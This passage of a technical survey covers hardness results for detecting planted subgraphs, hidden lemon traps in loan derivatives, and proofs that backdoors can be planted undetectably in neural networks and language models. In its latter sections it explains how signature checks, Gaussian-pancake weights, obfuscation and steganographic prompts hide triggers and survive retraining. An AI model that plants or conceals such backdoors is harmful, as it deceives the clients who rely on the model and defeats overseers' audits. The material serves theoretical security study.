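In *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, Elimelech and Huleihel (2025) worked out the conditions under which such polynomials fail to detect a given subgraph planted in a random graph with fixed link probabilities. Roughly, all polynomials of degree up to order log n fail if the subgraph has far fewer than n links in total and far fewer than √n links at each node. For a clique, both conditions give the known threshold of √n nodes. They also report a proof by Hajek, Wu and Xu that, for a range of sparser graphs, detecting a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as detecting a planted clique.

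Locating a group has a similar barrier. According to *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs*, low-degree polynomials can't locate a fully linked two-row group if its smaller row has far fewer than √n nodes.

These results are about problems closely related to the derivatives problem. They assume that links occur independently, so planting a group adds links to the graph. A bank's trap only rearranges links, because each derivative and each class has a fixed number of loans. The results make it more plausible that traps are hard to find, but they don't establish this for the bank's graph.

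The inference from "low-degree polynomials fail" to "every efficient test fails" has also become less secure. Samuel Hopkins stated it as a precise conjecture in a 2018 thesis. The conjecture requires that the honest graph be uniformly random and that the planted distribution treat all nodes alike. It also requires noise, meaning that a small random fraction of the links is redrawn before the test. The noise is needed because some exact algebraic methods succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. Gaussian elimination, for example, can tell whether a system of equations has a solution, but a few random errors make it fail.

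Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted a version of the conjecture that also covers algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time. They hid the values of a random polynomial inside a random graph. Any three points with different horizontal positions lie on some parabola or straight line, so three values of a random one look completely random, and only a fourth reveals the pattern. Likewise, when the polynomial has a very high degree, any small set of links looks random. Methods from error-correcting codes can still recover the polynomial when noise has corrupted most of its values. The resulting test takes about n to the power log n steps, mostly to search for the rows that hold the values.

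Mao (2026) disproved the polynomial-time version in July 2026. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* constructs a distribution of graphs in which every set of up to about (log n)² links is exactly uniform, and the exponent can be any larger constant. Mao's test picks about √n nodes and lists the links from each to a small set of reference nodes. It then extends each list with products of its entries and checks whether the extended lists are linearly independent. They almost always are in an honest graph and almost never are in a planted one, even after a little noise. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Mao reached the final construction in discussions with GPT 5.6 and used GPT 6 to speed up the test.

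Neither algorithm finds a booby trap, because both exploit algebraic structure that their inventors planted and that a bank does not create when it packs lemons at random. Buhai and colleagues come closest to the derivatives setting with a variant for arrays whose sides have different lengths, where their test runs in polynomial time. But that array has three dimensions, two of them only √(log n) long, whereas a portfolio is a two-dimensional table with many rows and columns.

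The counterexamples weaken the low-degree evidence. Buhai and colleagues recommend significant caution when such evidence is the main reason to believe that a new and little-studied problem is hard. For planted cliques, they put more weight on decades of failed attempts to find better algorithms. The derivatives problem falls between these two cases, since researchers have studied planted dense subgraphs heavily but the bank's version much less.

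In *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (November 2026), Chen and Li still listed planted dense subgraphs among the problems whose computational limits the low-degree method has predicted correctly. They also proved that if low-degree polynomials fail to detect a nearly tree-like structure planted in a sparse graph, no test of any kind can detect it once noise is added. A dense trap is far from tree-like, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

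### Looking for the trap after the losses

Buyers learn more once loans default. In the basic model, every lemon loan defaults, whereas all 17 loans in a good class default only about once in 131,000 times. In the portfolio of 1,000 pools and 600,000 classes, a buyer would see all 600 lemon classes fail completely, along with about five good ones. The buyer could then easily look up which pools contained the failed classes.

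A wide safety margin also exposes the bank, because honest derivatives then almost never fail and nearly all the failures come from the trap. The margin that makes lemons harmless in an honest portfolio, which grows like √(D log D), is wide enough to cause this. With a fixed margin of three standard deviations, enough honest derivatives fail to hide the rigged ones, but then even evenly spread lemons are costly. For binary CDOs, the strongest form of the result is therefore incompatible with a trap that stays hidden after the losses.

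Arora and colleagues next made the lemons harder to spot by drawing each class's default rate uniformly at random, between 0.2 and 0.8 for a good class and between 0.5 and 0.8 for a lemon. Lemon loans then default 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for good loans, so the seller still profits from concentrating the lemons. But half the good classes have rates in the lemons' range, so even a buyer who knew the exact rate of all 600,000 classes could only narrow the search for the 600 lemons to about 300,000 candidates.

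In a pool of 10,000 loans, 600 lemons that always default raise the expected number of defaults by 300. The bank needs 2,000 disguised lemons to get the same effect, which makes the trap denser and easier to find before the sale.

Two theorems support the idea that such a trap can stay hidden. Theorem 10 uses a different random graph, in which the number of loans varies between derivatives and the bank adds the trap's links on top of the others. The buyer can then tell from the numbers of links alone that there is a trap, so the theorem concerns only locating it. If locating the trap is hard before the losses, it remains hard in a portfolio with twice as many classes when the buyer also knows which classes failed.

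Arora and colleagues only sketch the proof. They start with a portfolio whose outcomes are unknown, label all its classes as failed, add an equal number of new classes labelled as sound, and link the new classes to the derivatives at random. Anyone who could find the trap in the enlarged portfolio could therefore find it in the original. Knowing the outcomes only rules out half the classes.

Theorem 11 applies this to classes with varying default rates. It requires the probability density for good classes to be at least half the density for lemons at every rate. The example only just meets this condition, because between 0.5 and 0.8 the density is 1/0.6 for good classes and 1/0.3 for lemons. The bank can then raise the lemon cost with a trap that buyers can't locate even after the losses.

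Buyers in this model can tell whether the bank planted a trap, so neither theorem proves that they can't. Both theorems also assume that locating the trap is hard, which Arora and colleagues couldn't derive from the densest subgraph assumption. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* gives some evidence that locating is hard, because it finds a similar gap between detecting and locating a block of slightly raised values hidden in a table of random noise. But that conclusion relies on the low-degree heuristic, so it is also less secure than it was.

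### Fines and public coin tosses

Arora and colleagues consider two remedies. In the first, buyers add a contract clause requiring the seller to pay a large fine if anyone later finds a denser group than chance should produce. In the second, the seller assigns loans to pools using random coin flips from a trusted public authority.

Both remedies have a problem because sellers often have to build pools under other constraints, such as diversification. They can't simply follow the coin tosses, and they may not know whether the resulting pools contain a dense group. A buyer might then find one, by luck or with a lot of computing, and collect the fine from an honest seller. Limiting the fine to the price of the derivative doesn't solve this, because a buyer who knows about the group can wait to see how the loans perform before deciding whether to cancel the sale.

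Without a trusted authority, a seller might generate the random numbers by applying a cryptographic hash function to the current time. Zuckerman points out that the seller can still try many different times, or number the assets in different ways, and keep the most profitable result. A fixed sequence such as the digits of π removes the choice of time, but nobody has proved that it produces a fair layout.

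Arora and colleagues also suggest changing the payout formula. The usual formula depends on the total number of defaults, which a few lemons can shift. Some other functions of the same defaults would take many more lemons to shift, and existing algorithms might find such a dense cluster of them. They leave the details to a later paper.

### A layout that comes with a proof

Zuckerman's proposal to prescribe a fixed layout works because mathematicians can construct graphs that provably contain no dense groups, even though checking an arbitrary graph for them is hard. A regulator could require sellers to use such a graph, or sellers could adopt one to attract buyers. Anyone can quickly check that a seller has followed it. The seller still decides which class goes in which position, but no arrangement makes much difference.

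The graphs are expanders, in which every small set of nodes has many different neighbours. Suppose each class has C loans, all in different derivatives. Then ℓ lemon classes can affect at most Cℓ derivatives. In a suitable expander, every set of ℓ classes has loans in at least (C − s)ℓ derivatives, where s is small compared with C.

With C = 100, s = 5 and 1,000 lemon classes, there are 100,000 lemon loans, spread across at least 95,000 derivatives. At most 5,000 loans are left over to be additional lemons in those derivatives, so at least 90,000 derivatives contain exactly one lemon, wherever the seller puts the lemons. Two placements can differ only in how the remaining 10,000 or so lemon loans are distributed.

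Zuckerman turned this into a bound on value. Let δ be the difference in expected payoff between a good loan and a lemon. Moving the lemons changes the expected value of any one tranche, summed over all the derivatives, by at most 2sℓδ. Without an expander, the corresponding bound is Cℓδ. In the example, the expander reduces the possible gain from manipulation to a tenth of that bound.

The proof allows for more realistic loans than the original model. Defaults may depend on shared conditions, such as the state of the economy, as long as they are independent once those conditions are fixed. Lemons may have some value, provided that under any conditions a good loan is at least as likely as a lemon to pay any given amount. If this last condition fails, a weaker bound holds, with δ replaced by the full expected value of a good loan.

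For the graph itself, Zuckerman adapted a construction by Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan so that every derivative has the same number of loans. It achieves

s = 2(2C)^α × log_C(N) × log_C(M), for ℓ up to (sM/(8C³))^α.

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. A larger value covers more lemons but weakens the guarantee. Most random graphs are better expanders than this, but nobody knows how to certify one efficiently, which was also the buyer's original problem.

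The guarantee applies only when there are fewer lemon loans than derivatives, because otherwise most of the affected derivatives can't contain exactly one lemon. The portfolio of 1,000 pools has about 10,000 lemon loans, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, or to the setting that Arora and colleagues chose for their CDO-squared. The guarantee also covers only ordinary tranches, while the worst losses in the original model came from binary CDOs and CDO-squareds. Zuckerman lists CDO-squareds as an open problem.

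Even for ordinary tranches, the guarantee is weak where the densest subgraph assumption applies. That assumption needs well over √N lemon classes. If there are fewer derivatives than classes, Zuckerman's formula covers that many lemons only when α is above 1/2, which makes s larger than √C. The theorem then limits the loss from dishonest placement to 2sn/C. This bound is higher than n/√C, which is roughly the loss that Arora and colleagues calculated for a hidden trap. The prescribed layout may do better than the bound, but the proof doesn't show that it beats an ordinary layout in these cases. When lemons are scarcer, the guarantee can be much stronger.

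### How well the model fits real deals

The model's most questionable assumption is that defaults in different classes are independent. In the earlier example, a pool of 10,000 loans has an average default rate of 50%. If the rate for the whole market varies with the economy, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of about 500 instead of 50. If the safety margin is still three standard deviations, 600 lemons raise the chance of failure from 0.13% to about 0.5%, compared with 99.9% when defaults are independent.

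Arora and colleagues reply that investors can hedge against market-wide risk, for example with an industry price index, leaving only independent risk. They also extend their results to a Gaussian copula, a standard model of correlated defaults, in which loans are correlated within a class but independent across classes. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the danger from hidden lemons depend on how completely the hedge removes the shared risk. If much of that risk remains, the seller gains little from packing lemons.

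Another weakness is that the analysis is asymptotic, whereas real deals have fixed sizes. Arora and colleagues concede this mismatch and say it makes their parameters hard to compare with real ones. They add that a bank may find even a polynomial-time method such as semidefinite programming too slow. This helps the seller in practice but doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes a buyer who can run every polynomial-time test.

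The model uses a random graph to represent the diversified portfolios that sellers try to assemble. Real portfolios aren't random, so they may contain unusual groups for innocent reasons. A buyer who found such a group would therefore have weaker evidence of fraud than the model implies.

There is no direct evidence that any seller hid lemons in this way. Zuckerman writes, citing Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*, that sellers apparently did pack lemons into CDOs without buyers' knowledge before the 2008 crisis. But packing bad loans into a product is simpler than arranging them across many products so that no efficient test can find them. Arora and colleagues expect that historical data would be hard to use to test their theory, partly because no public record exists of each firm's derivative trades. The tampering might also be undetectable after the fact, which would make the theory hard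 to refute and the absence of known cases weak evidence either way.

Sellers didn't need such an elaborate scheme. According to Arora and colleagues, rating agencies mostly ran Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate losses by drawing many random outcomes from a few standard distributions. The agencies didn't try to calculate how much a seller could gain by placing lemons strategically, and buyers rarely saw a seller's whole portfolio. A bank could have passed those checks with a trap that a simple count of shared classes would expose. Arora and colleagues think most accounts of the crisis are probably right to blame faulty pricing models. Their result is more useful as a warning that better models wouldn't remove every pricing problem.

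Some derivatives are hard to price even when the seller is honest and has no private information. In *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (2014), Braverman and Pasricha studied options to buy or sell other options. They proved that when these can be nested without limit, pricing is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), even if both sides have a complete and correct model of the future. If a pricing program can only query the model for the asset's final value in different scenarios, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of layers of nesting. At a precision of one part in a thousand, three layers take around 10¹⁸ queries, so a firm with more computing power could have a real advantage.

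## The first proofs of undetectable backdoors, 2022

Before 2022, researchers knew about backdoors in machine learning models from experiments, many of which involved corrupting the training data. Each time someone published a way to detect them, someone else published a backdoor that escaped it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and two colleagues defined what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable and proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the paper, says in the Institute for Advanced Study's article *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022) that people hadn't considered this possible.

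### A client who delegates training

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept out of the training data, but such checks reveal little about rare inputs. Snoogle could build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved. It could then sell that change to applicants.

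Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret backdoor key. The second uses the key to change any input, by at most a fixed distance, so that the model classifies it the opposite way.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what the client expected to receive, so the definition refers to an honest training algorithm. The backdoor is undetectable if backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from those that the honest algorithm produces. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the client can read all the weights, and black-box undetectable if it holds when the client can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. (In much of the literature these terms describe what the attacker can do. Here they describe what the client can do.)

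An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, because measuring accuracy would then reveal it, so the inputs that trigger it must be extremely rare among ordinary inputs. By definition, it must also escape tests that nobody has invented yet. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had written in 2021 that their handmade backdoors introduced no artefacts, but their evidence was that existing detectors missed them.

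Another property, non-replicability, means that people without the key can't learn to use the backdoor by seeing it used. Even classifiers that no one has tampered with often have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the output. The definition therefore compares two attackers who have the model but not the key. One of them can also ask the key holder to alter as many inputs as an efficient algorithm has time to request. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests give that attacker at most a negligible advantage in producing a new adversarial example. For Snoogle, this would mean that customers couldn't learn to alter applications themselves by studying the altered ones they had bought.

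### A backdoor that opens to a signature

One of the paper's theorems uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The theorem requires a scheme in which an efficient attacker who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice still has only a negligible probability of producing a new valid message-signature pair. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers rarely make a weaker assumption than this.

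Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that uses a checksum. They divide the input's coordinates into n groups and choose a random pattern of n bits. The altered network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. If all n results match the pattern, the sign of one chosen coordinate determines the output. Otherwise the network behaves like the original. A given input matches a random pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing at most n signs. But the pattern is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the network can use the backdoor.

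A signature check solves this problem. The altered model treats each input as a message w, a single bit y and a possible signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model gives the output that y selects. Otherwise it gives the original model's output. The model contains only the public key, so the trainer, who keeps the secret key, can choose the output for any input by setting y and replacing σ with a valid signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input when signatures are n bits long.

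The input therefore needs enough bits that can change unnoticed to hold a signature, which is typically several hundred bits or longer. A photograph has enough, but a loan application with five short fields doesn't, so Snoogle's scheme illustrates the threat better than it illustrates this theorem.

The proof that the backdoor is black-box undetectable assumes that forging a signature is infeasible. The original and altered models give the same output on every input without a valid signature, so a client who can tell them apart by querying them must sometimes submit an input that contains one. Anyone could then forge a signature by running the client's test on the original model, checking each query with the public key, and keeping the first one that passes. If the client had an advantage of 0.01, at least 2% of runs would produce a forgery, which contradicts the assumption.

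A similar argument proves non-replicability, meaning that seeing altered inputs does not help an attacker make new adversarial examples. Suppose a method makes new adversarial examples from altered inputs. An attacker who has seen no altered inputs could replace the public key in a copy of the model with one from a newly generated pair, use the new secret key to produce as many altered inputs as the method needs, and run the method on them. Unless the method forges signatures, the example it finds also works on the original model.

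Anyone who reads the weights can detect this backdoor, because the signature check runs alongside the original network and a switch at the end chooses between the two outputs. A client who recognises the check can remove it, but they still can't find an input that would have triggered it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version based on lattice problems, which needs only four layers and looks more like an ordinary network, but they couldn't prove that it is white-box undetectable.

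### Random weights with a hidden direction

For white-box undetectability, the paper turns to models in which much of the network is random anyway. In the random Fourier features method, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, a network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ is a list of weights drawn from a normal distribution, bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training never changes these random numbers. It only chooses how much weight each unit has in a final sum, and the sign of the sum is the classification.

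The dishonest trainer first picks a secret list of numbers s, which is the key. The trainer then draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but always makes ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by some whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, a unit at 0.1 of a cycle gives 0.81, and after a shift of 3.5 cycles it gives −0.81. Because every unit reverses, so does the sum, whatever the final weights are. (The proof assumes that the sum isn't extremely close to zero to begin with.)

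The doctored weights lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With 100 coordinates and a key of length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the weights have a standard deviation of about 1. Someone who knows the key can see the layers immediately, but in most directions other than the key's, the distribution looks like an ordinary bell curve.

A client who could detect the backdoor could also tell pancakes from normal weights. Given weights of unknown origin, the client could use them as the hidden layer, train the final weights honestly, and run the detector on the resulting model. This model would be exactly the honest one if the weights were normal, or exactly the backdoored one if they were pancakes. The argument works for any efficient method of training the final weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

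Pancakes are hard to detect because a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normally distributed numbers, and must decide whether the z values are all random numbers between 0 and 1 or all fractional parts of γ⟨y, u⟩ + e, where u is a hidden direction, γ is a scaling factor and e is a small random error. In the second case, keeping only the pairs with z near 1/2 produces pancakes. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

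The proof starts from the worst-case assumption that problems on some lattices are hard for quantum computers, and derives the average-case hardness that a hidden backdoor needs. It doesn't depend on the structured versions of learning with errors for which Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm in November 2026.

The trainer can also confine the key to a small random subset of the coordinates. For an input with a million coordinates, the key could change only 100 of them and have length 20. Goldwasser and colleagues put the distance to naturally occurring adversarial examples at around the square root of the number of coordinates, which here is 1,000. But the smaller key weakens the guarantee, because the proof then shows only that detection is as hard as the 100-coordinate problem.

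The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the trainer proves to the client that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the model can still contain the backdoor unless the client also ensures that the random numbers are genuine.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Subtracting an original input from its altered version gives the key, so Snoogle would reveal it with its first sale. Anyone with the key could also confirm the tampering by calculating ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every unit and checking that the results cluster near half-integers, which would almost never happen with untampered weights.

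### Matching the key without knowing it

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a more serious weakness in the 2022 paper, which doesn't analyse whether someone without the key could produce equally strong adversarial examples. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding that, for the Fourier-feature backdoor, an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can.

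A likely explanation is that the cosines are sensitive to small changes in the input. If an outsider moves the input a distance of about 1 in a random direction, each cosine typically shifts by about a full cycle, with the exact amount differing between units. The final sum, averaged over all such moves, is almost exactly zero whatever the final weights are. It must therefore change sign often, and roughly half the moves should reverse the classification. The key in the example above has length 20, which is small compared with 1,000 but much larger than the change an outsider needs.

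The theorem about detection still holds, since the client can't tell whether the weights contain a backdoor. But in this case, the key seems to be of little use.

The white-box proofs also cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are set at random and not trained. Most networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Results for deeper networks came later.

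### A version based on sparse principal component analysis

The paper's other white-box backdoor relies on a different problem, sparse principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the task is to tell whether the data vary equally in all directions or slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

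The network again has one hidden layer of random weights, but its units are ReLUs, which output ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The classification is positive if the average output of the units exceeds a threshold. Honest weights have variance 1 in every direction. The dishonest trainer raises the variance to 1 + θ in a secret direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values of ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. Since ReLUs replace negative values with 0, a wider spread raises the average output, which can then exceed the threshold. The backdoor can only change a classification from negative to positive.

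Brennan and Bresler showed in 2019 that detecting the hidden direction is at least as hard as detecting a planted clique, provided that the number of units is proportional to the number of coordinates d and the key involves fewer than about √d coordinates. A client who could find this backdoor by reading the weights could therefore refute the planted clique conjecture.

This key also gives its holder little extra power. An honest network of this kind roughly measures the length of its input, with an average of about 0.4 for an input of length 1. With θ = 1, the largest value in the paper's definition, adding twice the secret direction raises the average to about 1.2. Anyone can get the same result by tripling the input, which is a change of the same length. Someone without the key who wants to change only a few coordinates needs a change about 1.4 times as long. Goldwasser and colleagues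 say they did not try to optimise this construction, which they include to show that the approach works with more than one hard problem.

### What this means for robustness certificates

Much research on adversarial examples aims to certify that a model has none. Suppose an honest algorithm always produces such robust models, and a dishonest trainer has an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm. Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example, but no efficient test can distinguish the model from a robust one. An efficient certifier must therefore approve backdoored models at nearly the same rate as honest ones, so honest trainers can't use it to prove that their models are robust, just as honest sellers of derivatives can't prove that their portfolios are unrigged.

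Goldwasser and colleagues call this "a significant theoretical roadblock" and say that it applies to any robust training method anyone might invent. The claim holds for certifiers that only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with every training algorithm. But the 2022 theorems leave room for certifiers that read the weights, which could detect the signature check. The white-box backdoors would defeat such a certifier, but the proofs cover only two families of models, and the calculations above suggest that even honest models in those families aren't robust to changes as large as the key.

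Adding the signature backdoor to a robust model gives every input an adversarial example, but only the key holder can find any. A client who hires experts to attack the model will not discover the backdoor, because their attacks will fail just as they would on the honest version. In 2020, Garg, Jha and colleagues had used signatures for the opposite purpose, to build classifiers whose adversarial examples no efficient attacker could find.

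The paper's theorems show that no efficient method can catch every backdoor in a classifier. Its conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible under standard assumptions is too broad if it means that every backdoor is undetectable, because a careless attacker may still leave one that is easy to find.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

In most natural versions of the signature backdoor, a client can't remove an undetected backdoor by training the model further with gradient descent, the standard method. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error. None of the client's data contain a valid signature, so the signature check always fails, and tiny changes to its weights don't change the output. Gradient descent therefore leaves those weights unchanged.

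Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that a trainer can replace any network that has a yes-or-no output with an equivalent one that gradient descent doesn't change. The new network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, or slightly alters how the votes are counted, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight. But a client who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious. The proof also doesn't cover changing many weights at once by some other method.

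The paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training. Retraining only the final weights of a Fourier-feature network wouldn't remove the backdoor, because the key reverses every unit regardless of those weights, but changing the hidden layer could. In the example with 100 coordinates and a key of length 20, random changes of about 0.025 to each hidden weight, or 2.5% of its typical size, would make the key's effect vary so much between units that it would almost stop working. Gradient descent doesn't make random changes, so ordinary training may not have the same effect.

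### Derivatives and backdoors compared

Goldwasser and colleagues' results have a similar structure to those in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, though they don't cite that paper.

| | Derivatives | Signature backdoor | Fourier-feature backdoor | ReLU backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants | The bank that builds the pools | The model's trainer | The model's trainer | The model's trainer |
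| Honest reference | Loans assigned to pools at random | The model before the trainer adds the check | The same training with genuinely random weights | The same training with genuinely random weights |
| Secret | Which loans are lemons and where the booby trap is | The signing key | A direction in which the weights form layers | A sparse direction in which the weights vary more |
| What the examiner sees | The whole portfolio | Outputs only | All the weights | All the weights |
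| Assumption | Planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect | One-way functions exist | Some lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Planted cliques are hard to detect |

In every column, an examiner with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering, at least when the trap or the model is large enough.

The assumptions differ in how much evidence supports them. The lattice and one-way function assumptions underlie widely used cryptography, while the bank's version of the dense subgraph problem has been studied much less. The ReLU backdoor most closely resembles the derivatives result, since a planted clique is an extreme case of a planted dense subgraph.

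The signature theorem applies to models of realistic size, because signature schemes are already secure at the lengths in everyday use. But hiding the booby trap in a portfolio well might require more loan classes than any bank could have.

A bank starts out knowing which loans are bad and profits from where it puts them, whereas a trainer needs no prior knowledge and creates its secret by generating a key. If the bank's pools don't look random, it can cite the need for diversification, but a trainer who is supposed to use random weights has no comparable reason to choose them another way.

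A booby trap lowers the portfolio's expected payoff from the day of the sale, so the losses may eventually provide evidence against the bank. A backdoored model, by contrast, is as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs and does no harm until someone uses the key.

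## Extending the proofs to deep networks and language models, 2024 to 2026

In 2022, proofs that a client who reads the weights can't detect a backdoor covered only networks with a single hidden layer of random units. By July 2026, proofs also covered deep networks that the trainer scrambles before release and deep networks whose first layer stays random throughout training. Companies don't normally train language models in either of these ways.

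### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) begin with a backdoor activated by a password. If the least significant digits of the input contain the password, the altered network gives the output that the neighbouring digits specify. Anyone who reads the network can find the password, as with the checksum pattern in the 2022 paper.

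Obfuscation can hide the password by rewriting a program so that it does the same job with similar computing resources but is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. This guarantee does not directly cover a backdoored network and an honest one, because they differ on some inputs. The proof therefore uses an intermediate network with a password check that no input can pass.

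In simplified form, the argument uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a 128-bit key into a 256-bit string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. The intermediate network contains a truly random 256-bit string, and its backdoor activates only when given a key that the generator stretches into exactly that string. There are 2¹²⁸ keys and 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that any such key exists is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, nothing can activate the backdoor, and the intermediate network gives the same outputs as the honest one. After obfuscation, no efficient test can tell the two networks apart.

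The backdoored network differs from the intermediate one only in its string, which the trainer made by choosing a key and stretching it with the generator. A client who noticed the difference could also tell the generator's output from random strings. Since neither step is detectable, the backdoored network is indistinguishable from the honest one.

The full theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under those assumptions, a trainer can backdoor any network that is trained and then obfuscated, and the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The 2022 paper had left open whether one backdoor could be both.

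### Why the honest model must be obfuscated too

An obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary one, so a client expecting an ordinary one would notice immediately. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which every trainer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. The trainer converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

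They argue that companies have good reason to do this because weights can reveal how a company built its model and even parts of the training data. But the known methods are much too slow. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions of this kind as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own "purely theoretical". They leave open whether a weaker tool than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough, and whether the informal obfuscation methods programmers already use could give a practical version.

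They also think it unlikely that a theorem this strong could cover every training method. If the agreed method uses no random numbers, there is only one honest model for a given set of data, and a client who repeats the training will notice any change.

The theorem is perhaps most useful as a reason to refuse obfuscated models, because a client who accepts one can read all the weights but learns little more from them than from queries. In 2021, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used similar tools to build a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well. A client with fresh labelled examples would quickly detect that model, but not the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

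Text has no least significant digits to alter, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent. They assume the attacker has a function that rewords a prompt so that it carries hidden bits and still reads naturally. If each word could carry one bit, a 128-bit key would take 128 words, and a signature would take several hundred more. The result applies to language models in principle, but only to obfuscated ones.

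### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation by tampering only with random numbers, as the 2022 white-box backdoors did. Their July 2026 theorem covers deep networks that meet these conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table of m × n normally distributed random weights, where m is smaller than n. Training never changes these weights.
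- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

These conditions are restrictive, but each has some precedent. A random layer of this kind roughly preserves the distances between inputs (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so engineers use such layers to compress data. Some researchers limit how much a network can stretch distances to make it more robust. However, the condition on shrinking excludes most classifiers. It requires every layer after the first to be at least as wide as the one before it, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs always maps some different inputs to the same output.

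This backdoor lets its holder make an unusually large change to an input that hardly affects the output. Most research on adversarial examples concerns the reverse, small changes to an input that greatly change the output. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs δ-colliding if their outputs are at most δ apart.

The key is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. For any input x, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x, and the later layers can't increase the difference much. The key gives its holder less power than the 2022 backdoors did, because the holder can change the input while keeping the output nearly the same but can't choose a new output. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that this backdoor could still cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems.

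They also define how much the key is worth:

backdoor strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs) ÷ (largest output difference between x and x + z).

A strength above 1 means that the key does something no efficient outsider can do. The 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1.

Theorem 7 states that any efficient method of training such networks has a backdoored version with two properties. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, with all their weights visible, is at most of order √(m/n). (This distance is the quantity Δ that limits every player in the guessing game.) And if certain lattice problems are hard, the backdoor strength is at least of order

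2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × β),

where β is the largest factor by which the later layers stretch any distance, divided by the smallest.

### A secret that honest models also contain

The theorem works because a random layer already contains patterns that could serve as keys. For example, when n = 100 and m = 10, each of the ten rows adds or subtracts 100 random weights according to a pattern of 100 signs, and the total is typically around 10 in size. A row's total is within 0.012 of zero about once in 1,000 times, and all ten totals are that small about once in 2¹⁰⁰ times. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, an untampered layer contains about one such pattern on average. If the tolerance doubles to 0.024, the average rises to about 1,000.

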